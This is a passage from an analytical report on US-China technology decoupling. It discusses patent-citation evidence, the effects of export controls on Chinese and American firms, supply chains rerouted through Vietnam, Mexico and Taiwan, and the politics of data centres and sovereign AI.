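Han and colleagues explain the loop in terms of learning. Chinese companies adopt foreign technology, master it and then need it less, so the two countries' work in the field begins to separate. Separation makes it harder for those companies to follow new developments abroad, so they fall behind by the time the next wave of technology arrives and must turn to foreign work again.

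The paper gives high-speed rail as an example. Between 2004 and 2006 China bought trains from foreign manufacturers on condition that they transferred the technology, and Chinese companies then learned to build their own. This illustrates the first half of the loop, in which learning leads to separation, but not the later return to foreign technology.

Han and colleagues found the loop using a model that predicts each score from the previous two years of both. Past decoupling improved the prediction of later dependence, but that does not prove that decoupling caused it. The two scores are also calculated partly from the same numbers. In the invented example, if American inventors cited fewer Chinese patents and *U* fell from 0.05 to 0.01, decoupling would rise from 0.875 to 0.895 and dependence from 0.15 to 0.19, even though Chinese inventors had not changed their behaviour. The result held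 when the researchers removed the overlap between the two scores in the same year. But a rise in dependence two years later could still mean that Americans were paying less attention to Chinese work, rather than that China needed more American technology.

SCCEI's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a plain-language account of the draft, presents the loop as evidence of tension between China's wish to progress independently and its ability to do so. Neither the published article's abstract nor the 2026 summary mentions the loop, so it deserves less weight than the findings they repeat.

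The loop also depends on China being able to return to foreign technology when it falls behind. Chinese foundries cannot buy EUV machines, even though Chinese engineers can still read American patents. For products under export control, falling behind might therefore lead to a longer delay instead of renewed integration.

### What happened to Chinese companies

Decoupling could hurt Chinese innovation, because engineers with less access to foreign ideas may invent less, or help it, because companies that can no longer copy or buy a technology have more reason to develop their own. Han, Jiang and Mei matched each listed company with the field where it had the most patents, then examined how the company performed after decoupling in that field increased.

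Chinese companies patented more but earned less as decoupling increased. According to slides from August 2022, a rise in decoupling large enough to reverse the whole change between 2000 and 2019 was associated with 12.4 per cent more patents a year later. Return on invested capital (a company's profit relative to the money put into it) fell by 0.6 percentage points, or 7.6 per cent of the average. Productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) fell 2.3 per cent over two to three years.

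The evidence is strong for patents but marginal for profit and productivity. The 2026 summary reports the same pattern and attributes it to companies "reinventing the wheel" by spending money to develop things that already existed abroad. American companies showed little effect, probably because they led in most fields and had less to learn from China.

The findings on the effects of government policy changed more between versions. In 2012 Beijing began giving extra support to seven "strategic emerging industries", including information technology and biotechnology. Both versions found that these fields became more integrated with the United States, although Washington saw the policy as an attempt to replace foreign technology.

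| | Draft, January 2022 | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in industries Beijing promoted | Heavily subsidised ones filed 11.7% fewer patents but became 5.2% more productive | Cash flow and market value rose; patents and productivity did not improve |
| Companies in fields under American sanctions | Patents fell 8.7% and productivity 1.8%; market value rose in the later period | Performance suffered |
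| Companies in related fields | Not examined | Performance fell downstream; productivity and innovation rose upstream |

"Upstream" and "downstream" here refer to patent citations, not sales. If patents for telecoms equipment often cite patents for chips, chips are upstream of telecoms. Invention in chips would then increase after sanctions on telecoms companies, perhaps because those companies needed domestic chip technology. Results in telecoms would worsen after sanctions on chip companies.

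Sanctioned fields also became more integrated with the United States, the opposite of what Washington intended. Han and colleagues point to trade and the movement of people, which sanctions had not reversed (about 373,000 Chinese students were at American universities in 2019–20). They also concede that Washington may have sanctioned fields that would have integrated even faster without sanctions.

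*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies affected by restrictions with a more closely matched group. In 2007 the United States tightened controls on exports that might help the Chinese military. Officials first proposed controls on 77 categories of product, then removed 18 after considering their military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries could supply them. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with those that had imported only products in the 18 removed.

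The value of the affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of its earlier average. Their imports of those products from all countries fell 55.4 per cent, so other suppliers did not fully replace the American products. The companies' research spending rose 49.1 per cent and their patent applications 41.3 per cent. Chinese companies that had supplied them with similar products applied for more than four times as many patents in the controlled technologies.

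These results fit Han, Jiang and Mei's finding that innovation increased upstream. However, the 18 exempt products were not a random sample. Officials kept controls on products with more military value, and Beijing may have been funding research on them for the same reason. The 2007 rule also restricted many fairly ordinary goods, and a company that can replace an electrical component in a few years may need much longer to replace an EUV machine.

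Chinese companies on the US Entity List suffer much more than others in their field. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that being added to the list reduced a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its employment by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent. Solvency did not change significantly, so on average the listed companies shrank but stayed in business.

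Some of the lost business may only have moved to other companies. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically track whether listed companies set up related firms to continue the work or transferred patents to them. For example, Huawei's revenue would have fallen when it sold Honor, but Honor kept making phones. Still, losses this large suggest that listing hurts most of the companies it targets. Other Chinese companies can gain by replacing the American suppliers.

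### What American suppliers lost

American companies lose sales when Washington restricts their customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), used supplier records to identify American companies that sold to Chinese organisations on three BIS lists. It compared each supplier, from three years before a listing to three years after, with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers.

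The suppliers lost more Chinese business than the rules required. They became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might pass goods to a listed one, or end up on a list itself.

The American suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries within three years. Their revenue fell 8.6 per cent and employment 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies, and their banks lent them less and charged more. The listed Chinese companies adapted better, replacing lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

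Investors anticipated some of the damage. In the 20 days after a listing, American suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 per cent further than the wider market's movement would predict. This extra fall erased $857 million of the average supplier's market value, and $130 billion across all 156 suppliers in the sample between 2010 and 2022. These figures reflect the losses investors expected and do not measure lost profit.

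The study provides stronger evidence on lost relationships than on lost sales, because it counts customers without accounting for how much each one buys. A chip designer that loses ten Chinese customers but sells far more to Microsoft would still appear to have found no replacements. The study's data end in 2022 or 2023, so it mostly covers listings of particular companies and provides less evidence on the national chip controls.

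*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that export controls reduced total American exports to China between 2017 and 2021. Individual suppliers lost business, but other sales may have kept the total up. Washington licensed billions of dollars in sales to Huawei during those years, and other Chinese companies may have bought more in case they were restricted next.

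Some evidence suggests that the damage also extends beyond the restricted sales. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that American companies affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these effects.

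In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement for selling its H20 chip in China had cost it $2.5 billion in sales in the quarter just ended. For the next quarter, it forecast revenue of $45 billion, which would have been about $8 billion, or 18 per cent, higher without the restriction. These figures exclude the $4.5 billion charge for unusable stock and orders.

More recent losses are harder to attribute. Beijing had already limited how many licensed Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy before Nvidia stopped shipping them to China in the autumn of 2026, so even unrestricted American licences would not have restored all the lost sales.

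*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses a model from the think tank ITIF to estimate that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year if they stopped selling to China altogether. Of that, Chinese chip companies would gain $9 billion, and competitors in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan would gain a combined $62 billion. The estimate assumes that those competitors could expand and that their governments would let them sell to China. Neither the United States nor China is proposing a complete break.

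### Did American chip companies innovate less?

So far, the evidence on the largest American companies does not support critics of the controls, who argue that lost Chinese revenue will leave American companies with less to spend on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared the research spending of 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries in the two years before and after two rounds of restrictions.

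| Restriction | Measure | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Research spending | About +30% | About +30% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Controls of October 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

The companies affected by the October 2022 controls sold advanced chips and equipment for AI, and demand for both soared after ChatGPT appeared the following month. CSIS offers this demand as one explanation for the companies' research spending, along with government subsidies, their strong market positions and their continued work with leading customers outside China. The companies might have spent still more without the controls, so their spending does not show that the controls encouraged research.

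CSIS's choice of companies also makes a reassuring result more likely. It studied companies that were in a leading chip index in September 2024, and any that the restrictions had badly weakened might have dropped out by then. It classed companies as affected or unaffected based on what they had told investors, so a company that had not disclosed its losses would count as unaffected.

The CSIS and New York Fed studies are compatible because they measure different things. In the New York Fed study, Crosignani and colleagues found lower revenue and employment across many industries, but no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment. Companies often protect long-term projects when sales fall, and a very profitable chip company can do so more easily than a small equipment supplier. If the AI boom ended, companies would find it harder to absorb lost Chinese sales.

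Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, has argued publicly that the controls weaken American companies. In reply, CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that companies lose sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. It says the larger danger is that foreign suppliers help China develop substitutes, which Chinese companies then sell worldwide.

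That standard is reasonable, but the New York Fed results do not show that the controls meet it. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. Controls that allies share should do better, but the data end too soon to show whether Dutch and Japanese equipment restrictions have helped.

### Knowledge flows and joint research

Companies apply for patents abroad to protect their inventions there, so these applications are another way to track how technology moves between countries. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined monthly applications from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 narrow fields. They found that the growing dispute had no significant effect on applications overall, but applications fell sharply in a limited number of fields.

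Damage was more likely in fields that relied heavily on basic science and in those where China was closer to catching up. Applications from the United States to China and from China to the United States tended to fall in different fields, which suggests that different policies were responsible. Yang and colleagues conclude that American policy really was a "small yard, high fence" in those years.

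That conclusion is too strong. An American company may stop applying for Chinese patents because it expects to sell less in China, and Chinese engineers can still read its American patents online. The study therefore measures where companies expected to do business more than what engineers knew. It also ends before US restrictions expanded to cover advanced chips for every buyer in China.

There is evidence that sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at targeted Chinese companies, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Joint research can pass on skills that patents don't describe. The Chinese companies that already had many patents suffered less. American companies with Chinese research partners in the same fields also produced fewer patents.

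Albertson and colleagues, however, list four studies that found increases in innovation, research spending or patenting after the United States added Chinese companies to the Entity List. The effect may depend on what a company has lost. A company that can no longer buy an American component has a clear problem that it can hire engineers to solve, whereas losing American research partners may leave it with fewer ideas to work with.

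### What patents miss

A patent makes an invention public, so companies often keep manufacturing methods secret. If SMIC found a way to make more working chips from each wafer, it would have good reason to keep the method secret, especially if it depended on equipment under export control. Liu and colleagues note that technological progress related to national security is hard to measure because it is sensitive. Patents also miss some advances that companies publish freely. DeepSeek described much of its work on efficient training in technical reports, and American patent documents rarely mention Chinese AI models.

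Weak patents cause the opposite problem. China has granted more patents a year than the United States since 2015, but many patents in both countries have little scientific value. These weak patents can distort citation scores as well as simple counts. Suppose China added 1,000 worthless patents that nobody cited to the invented example. *C* would double to 0.4 and *U* would halve to 0.025, because both formulas use the number of Chinese patents. Decoupling would fall from 0.875 to about 0.79 and dependence would rise from 0.15 to 0.375, although nobody had learned anything new.

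To check whether worthless patents explained the growth in integration, Han and colleagues repeated their calculation using only Chinese patents that the owners had paid to renew at least three times. The trends were similar, so worthless patents are probably not the explanation. Citations are still an imperfect record of learning, because patent examiners must search for earlier inventions and may cite some that the inventor never saw.

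The delay in patent data is the hardest problem to fix. A Chinese company that began work on a substitute in October 2022 might have applied for a patent in late 2024. The application would usually be published about 18 months later, in the first half of 2026, and citations would take several more years to accumulate. Citation data will therefore not reliably show how Chinese companies responded to the October 2022 controls until close to 2030.

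## Has dependence moved to third countries?

Trade data show the effects of decoupling years sooner than patent data do, and they show a steep fall in direct US imports from China. But customs data record where a finished product comes from, so a laptop imported from Vietnam counts as Vietnamese even if many of its parts are Chinese. The fastest-growing US imports, AI chips and servers, also come largely from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

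### Direct imports and Chinese value added

Suppose an American retailer imports a $1,000 laptop assembled in China. The parts are worth $800, including $400 of Chinese parts, and assembly adds $200. The manufacturer then moves assembly to Vietnam and keeps buying the same parts.

| | Assembled in China | Assembled in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Import recorded from China | $1,000 | $0 |
| Chinese parts | $400 | $400 |
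| Chinese assembly | $200 | $0 |
| Chinese value added | $600 | $400 |

In an example where assembly moves from China to a Vietnamese factory but the parts still come from China, direct imports from China fall to zero, but Chinese value added (the part of the price that pays for work done in China) falls by only a third. If nobody else makes those parts, Beijing can still stop production by withholding them from the Vietnamese factory.

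Lovely and Wan's *Made with China* traces Chinese value added through all American imports, using Asian Development Bank tables of what each country's industries buy from one another. Its publisher, the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE 2026), reports that China's direct share of American imports fell by 7 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while its share of the value added in those imports fell by only 2 percentage points.

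Rerouting does not explain the whole difference, because goods that came straight from China also contained foreign parts. If Chinese work made up 80 per cent of the value of those goods, a 7-point fall in direct imports would have removed 5.6 points of Chinese value added. The actual fall was 2 points, so Chinese parts inside other countries' goods would have replaced about 3.6 points. Tables of this kind also rely on averages, usually assuming that a Vietnamese industry uses the same mix of Chinese parts for American customers as for everyone else.

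### Which countries gained

*An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (Alfaro and Chor, 2025) covers more than 5,300 product categories. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 21 per cent in 2017 to 9 per cent in the first eight months of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026). Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan each gained more than 3 percentage points, while countries outside the top 20 suppliers gained very little. Total American imports still grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024.

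Tariffs caused much of the shift. The extra tariffs on Chinese products averaged 20 percentage points, and a tariff increase of that size reduced China's share of American imports of a product by about 5 points. American buyers paid about 71 per cent of the tariff through higher prices, so a 20 per cent tariff made a product roughly 14 per cent more expensive.

Companies first moved goods that other factories could start making quickly. From 2021 they also moved products that need specialised parts and long relationships with suppliers, apparently after concluding that the tariffs would last. Vietnam gained mostly in labour-intensive goods, including many it had not sold to the United States before. Mexico sold more of what it already made, and Taiwan's growth was overwhelmingly in computers and chips.

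Alfaro and Chor warned in an earlier paper, *Global Supply Chains*, that it was unclear whether such shifts would make the United States less dependent on Chinese supply chains. According to SupplyChainBrain, they thought some indirect links were growing stronger through China's trade with and investment in Vietnam and Mexico.

Freund, Mattoo and colleagues (2023), in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*, compared American imports in 2017 and 2022, product by product, to find what the countries that replaced China had in common. These were mostly large developing countries that were already good at making the product, and they tended to have close manufacturing links with China.

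Their measure of those links was an index of two-way trade in the same industry:

Index = 1 − |exports − imports| ÷ (exports + imports)

The index would be 0.8 if Vietnam sold China $40 million of electronics and bought $60 million, and 0 if it bought electronics from China but sold none back. A high score often means that factories in the two countries send each other parts. Freund and colleagues compared a country a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. In products where China was losing ground, the higher-ranked country's exports to the United States grew about 3 percentage points faster. The difference was 4.5 points in strategic industries, meaning those that include products the US government classes as advanced technology.

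The result is an association and does not measure how many Chinese parts were in the goods America imported. But it suggests that American tariffs benefited the countries most closely tied to Chinese industry. Those ties mattered most in the strategic industries, where China's share of American imports fell from 36.8 to 23.1 per cent.

Freund and colleagues also checked whether American buyers had spread their purchases more widely. They used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so that 1 means a single supplier. Suppose China has 60 per cent of a market and four other countries, including Vietnam, have 10 per cent each. The index is 0.40. If Vietnam takes half of China's share, the index falls to 0.28, and the market looks more diverse. But if the index is calculated without China, it rises from 0.25 to 0.39, because the buyers who left China all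 went to Vietnam. Something similar happened in the products where China lost the most market share, as American buyers relied less on China and, if anything, more on a few of its rivals.

### Longer supply chains

Company records show a similar pattern. *Mapping the realignment of global value chains* (Qiu, Shin and Zhang, 2023), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, maps which manufacturers supplied which others in December 2021 and September 2023. If company A supplies B and B supplies C, the distance from A to C is two steps. The average distance from Chinese suppliers to American customers rose from 9.18 steps to 10.11, while the average for all companies rose from 9.67 to 10.03.

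Firms from elsewhere in Asia replaced some of the Chinese companies that had supplied American customers directly. In information technology, China's share of direct suppliers fell, but the change was smaller when Qiu and colleagues also counted indirect suppliers. Supply chains grew longer without becoming more diverse. The average customer had 2.25 suppliers in 2021 and 2.23 in 2023.

These distances are more useful for comparing the two dates than for judging how much any American company depends on China. Qiu and colleagues counted every link equally, so a supplier of cardboard boxes counted as much as a supplier of processors. They also used a commercial database, and such databases cover large listed companies more fully than others, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Uncovering the complexities of global value chains* (2026). Customs agencies hold fuller records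 of individual shipments, but these are often confidential, and researchers can't combine records from different countries.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American imports from China fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, to $308.4 billion, while imports from Taiwan rose by 73 per cent, to $201.4 billion, according to Chinascope. In December 2025 the United States imported more from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades (Bloomberg Law, 2026). By February 2026 it had a larger goods deficit with Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam than with China, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026).

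American imports from Taiwan rose by about $85 billion in 2025, two-thirds of the fall in imports from China, but Taiwanese goods did not simply replace Chinese ones. Much of the longer-term shift towards Taiwan and Mexico came from demand for data-centre equipment, according to PIIE's *How did Trump’s 2025 trade war affect the decoupling of US-China supply chains?* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (2026) reports that the same demand helped push American goods imports to a record $365 billion in October 2026. Without the AI boom, China's share of American imports would have fallen less, because the total would have been smaller.

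Consumer electronics are a better example of decoupling. American imports of smartphones, laptops and games consoles held up in 2025 despite new tariffs on Chinese production, because multinational companies already had factories in India and Vietnam. Clothing importers did not make a similar shift away from China, perhaps because tariffs on other countries had risen almost as much. Imports from China kept falling even after a Supreme Court ruling lowered tariffs in 2026. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, noted that imports from Vietnam and Thailand were rising and suspected that some were Chinese goods.

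In illegal transshipment, exporters avoid a tariff by sending a Chinese product through another country and relabelling it. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists more than 40 countries where it sees a high risk of this, and collects estimates of its value ranging from $40 billion to $303 billion a year. The lowest estimate is from Goldman Sachs, which tried to count only the rerouted trade. The highest, from the data company Altana, measures trade that might be exposed to evasion and is almost as large as all direct US imports from China in 2025.

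The report comes from an office that promotes tariffs, but it attributes some of the shift to real changes in production. Beijing has rejected the accusation (Ang 2026). Rhodium Group also found that transshipment explained only part of the change after the first Trump tariffs. The difference between transshipment and real production matters greatly for dependence, because the buyer of a relabelled Chinese pump relies on China as much as before, while a Vietnamese factory that makes most of the pump itself is a real alternative. Many goods fall between these two cases, and multinational companies often reroute goods through their own subsidiaries (SCCEI's *U.S.-China Economic Interdependence Has Shifted, Not Disappeared*).

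### Reliance on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for AI hardware

American dependence on foreign suppliers is more concentrated for AI hardware than for almost any other import. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, but TSMC makes almost all of the leading ones, as an article in Asia Times points out.

| Input | Main suppliers | Their position | American alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
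| Most advanced logic chips | TSMC | About 90% of world production, by a widely used estimate | Intel, which makes mostly its own designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | About four-fifths of sales in 2025 | Micron, which has made most of its supply in Japan and Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | The only maker | None |

TSMC's factories in Arizona have begun to change the first row. The company started volume production there in late 2024, using a process a generation behind its best, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in the United States. At that time the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona when it finishes building there. Most of the rest would presumably remain in Taiwan.

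TSMC's Arizona factory has not yet reduced US goods imports from Taiwan. They reached $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 51 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Demand has grown so fast that the factory can add to supply without replacing any imports. These figures understate US reliance on TSMC because they exclude its chips in servers assembled in Mexico.

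TSMC is a more urgent problem for the United States than ASML, because the supply of new AI chips would run out within months if TSMC's factories stopped. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines affects the country less directly, since a chip factory can keep using the machines it already has as long as ASML services them.

### Why leaving China can concentrate risk

Taiwan's government is friendly to Washington and has strong reasons to keep selling chips. The danger is a Chinese blockade or invasion, which would stop those sales. The island is about 160 kilometres from the mainland, and Beijing has never ruled out using force to take control of it.

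A second supplier gives less protection when the same event could stop both. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the United States has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing Chinese supplies and the same chance of losing Taiwanese ones. If the causes are unrelated, it would lose both in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If the main cause of each is a war over Taiwan, that would happen about once in 50 years. A blockade of Taiwan would probably not reach South Korea or Japan directly, but their shipping routes pass near Taiwan and their factories use Chinese minerals.

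TSMC was making the best chips in Taiwan all along, so American companies did not move AI chip production there from China. But after the 2018 tariffs, Taiwanese manufacturers that had assembled servers in China for American customers shifted much of that work to Taiwan and Mexico. This made Beijing less able to tax or withhold the servers, and made a crisis in Taiwan more damaging.

Chinese suppliers also remain in the business. China's exports of electronics, computers and circuit-board assemblies to its neighbours have increased, and Asia Times links much of the increase to American spending on AI. A server that counts as Taiwanese or Malaysian may therefore need both a TSMC processor and a Chinese circuit board.

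American export controls may also have slightly increased the danger of a war over Taiwan, because they reduced what China would lose in one. Before 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best chips TSMC made, so a war would have cut China off from them too. The controls have already cut off most of that supply. China would still lose a great deal, including the chips its companies rent abroad and the many ordinary ones they buy from TSMC. Beijing's decision about Taiwan will surely depend more on military and political risks than on chips.

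### Who operates data centres outside the United States?

Many other governments want to use AI without depending entirely on either the United States or China, and they commonly respond by building data centres at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs these data centres. It covers 775 existing and planned projects worth $360 billion in 123 countries, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024.

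| Operator | Projects | Investment | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including those in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to its own companies wherever they work. The US government could tell Microsoft to refuse a customer in Jakarta or to keep records of what that customer does. If Indonesian law forbade Microsoft to comply, the company would have to break one country's law.

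Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some authority over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They start with the 54 per cent that one research firm places on American soil and add 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. If all of them were American, the result would be 93 per cent. Other problems tend to overstate the American share. Chinese projects are poorly documented, and the 54 per cent appears to cover only very large (hyperscale) data centres, a business that American companies dominate. The researchers also began by asking an AI search tool about national computing projects and "partnerships with large companies", which was likely to turn up American cloud firms.

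Newer figures give a similar result for AI. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates place 72 per cent of AI compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent elsewhere. If American companies operate 56 per cent of the compute outside the two countries, Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 82 per cent of the total.

Using a domestic operator does not end a country's dependence on the United States, because the operator still needs chips. Every AI project in the review that disclosed its processors used American designs. Washington can therefore put pressure on a data centre through an American operator or through the chip supplier. A government that builds its own data centre usually removes only the first of these options.

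### Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule

Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia depend on the United States for chips, and many depend on China for customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly used Nvidia's GB300, one of its most advanced processors, through data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and Japan. Since November 2026 the data centres' operators have needed American licences to supply that much computing power to a Chinese company.

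Some operators have responded by trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to SemiAnalysis. An operator with 1,000 B200s and a single Chinese tenant could keep renting about 330 of them to that tenant without a licence, but would need other customers for the remaining 670. Those customers may be difficult to find, and lenders may have been counting on the long contracts Chinese customers had signed. The business was risky even before the rule. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 30 per cent of Malaysian projects, compared with 12 per cent overall.

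American cloud companies are the obvious replacements, and they have an advantage because they are exempt from the rule's country licences. If they rent the empty space, local operators will rely on the United States for customers as well as chips. The operators have little chance of switching to Chinese chips for now, because Huawei cannot make enough for buyers in China.

### The American AI Exports Program

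Washington's other approach is to make American technology easier to buy. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, which include chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. This was the next stage of the American AI Exports Program, which follows from a July 2025 executive order. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that some groups would offer a complete package on a continuing basis, while others would form for a single deal and supply only the parts required for it.

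A ministry with few AI specialists would find it convenient to buy one approved package instead of choosing and combining a dozen products, but it could then find it harder to switch suppliers. If the security software and applications are built around one company's chips and models, replacing any of them means testing the rest again.

The Gulf is the clearest example of what countries give in return for American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. The UAE had accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years. Governments negotiated these terms before the program called for proposals, so other buyers may not face the same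 demands.

Officials considered making such bargains routine. A draft rule that leaked in March 2026 would have applied light conditions to purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s. Buyers of more than 200,000 would have needed security promises from their government and matching investment in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, three days before inviting the export proposals, and a White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's views.

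Researchers at Fudan University conclude that the United States is becoming a gatekeeper that decides which countries may have advanced computing. A Chinese university has reason to describe American policy this way, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, raised a similar concern. He said the draft's worldwide scope suggested that Washington wanted bargaining power over allies rather than security.

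The bargain may still be good for the UAE. It has secured an agreement on a five-gigawatt AI campus, which few countries could get, and it publishes its own open-weight Falcon models. In return, it has accepted limits on working with China, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and its campus will depend on American chips that need American licences.

### Allied reactions to the June 2026 suspension

Allies had more reason to doubt American promises after the order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Companies and government users in friendly countries had no warning and usually no right to compensation, and the partners that the Commerce Department later approved were American. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

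The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead of American AI. That would make them safer from losing access only if they ran open-weight models themselves, since a Chinese company's hosted service can be cut off too.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the suspension with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to persuade China to build BeiDou and Europe to build Galileo, even though Europe had been allied with Washington for decades. The comparison explains why reassurance may not be enough, but it makes building an alternative look too easy, because an AI model falls behind its rivals within months while a navigation system works for many years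 after launch.

### What can sovereign AI replace?

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can run, and sometimes train, under its own control. Woodward and Rogoyski separate the parts that a country with little existing industry could afford from those it could not.

| Capability | Approximate cost | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Yes |
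| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes |
| Running models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Yes |
| Training a model that matches the best | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres and staff | Only for a handful of countries |

Running a good model is relatively cheap. Kimi K3's weights would fit on five servers with eight H100s each. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, those 40 chips would cost $1.2 million. One copy could serve only a limited number of people at once, so a government that wanted AI in every ministry and hospital would need many more copies, along with buildings, power and engineers. All of this would still cost far less than training such a model.

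Rising training costs make it hard for other countries to catch up. Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so in two years a country could match today's best model with an eighth of the computing power. But that model would be two years old, and the cost of training the best models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the leaders would by then be spending nearly six times as much as they do today.

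The European Union wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Together they would have fewer processors than the 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. Europe would also have to import the processors and pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity.

National projects also tend to bring foreign companies back in. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The index concludes that a country building its own data centres to avoid American cloud companies mostly becomes exposed to another part of the American industry. Building them still has some benefit, because installed chips keep working even if Washington refuses to sell the country new ones, whereas a country can lose access to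 a hosted model overnight.

An older model can translate documents, sort security alerts and decide which software to repair first. But it may not be enough to defend a power grid against attackers who have a better model, and several countries would have trouble affording one. For that work they will still want access to the best American models, preferably under an agreement that Washington cannot cancel without notice.

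Even the open-weight fallback depends on politics, since Washington or Beijing could restrict new Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of any weights they have lawfully obtained, and enough chips to run them, rather than rely on downloading a model when they need one.
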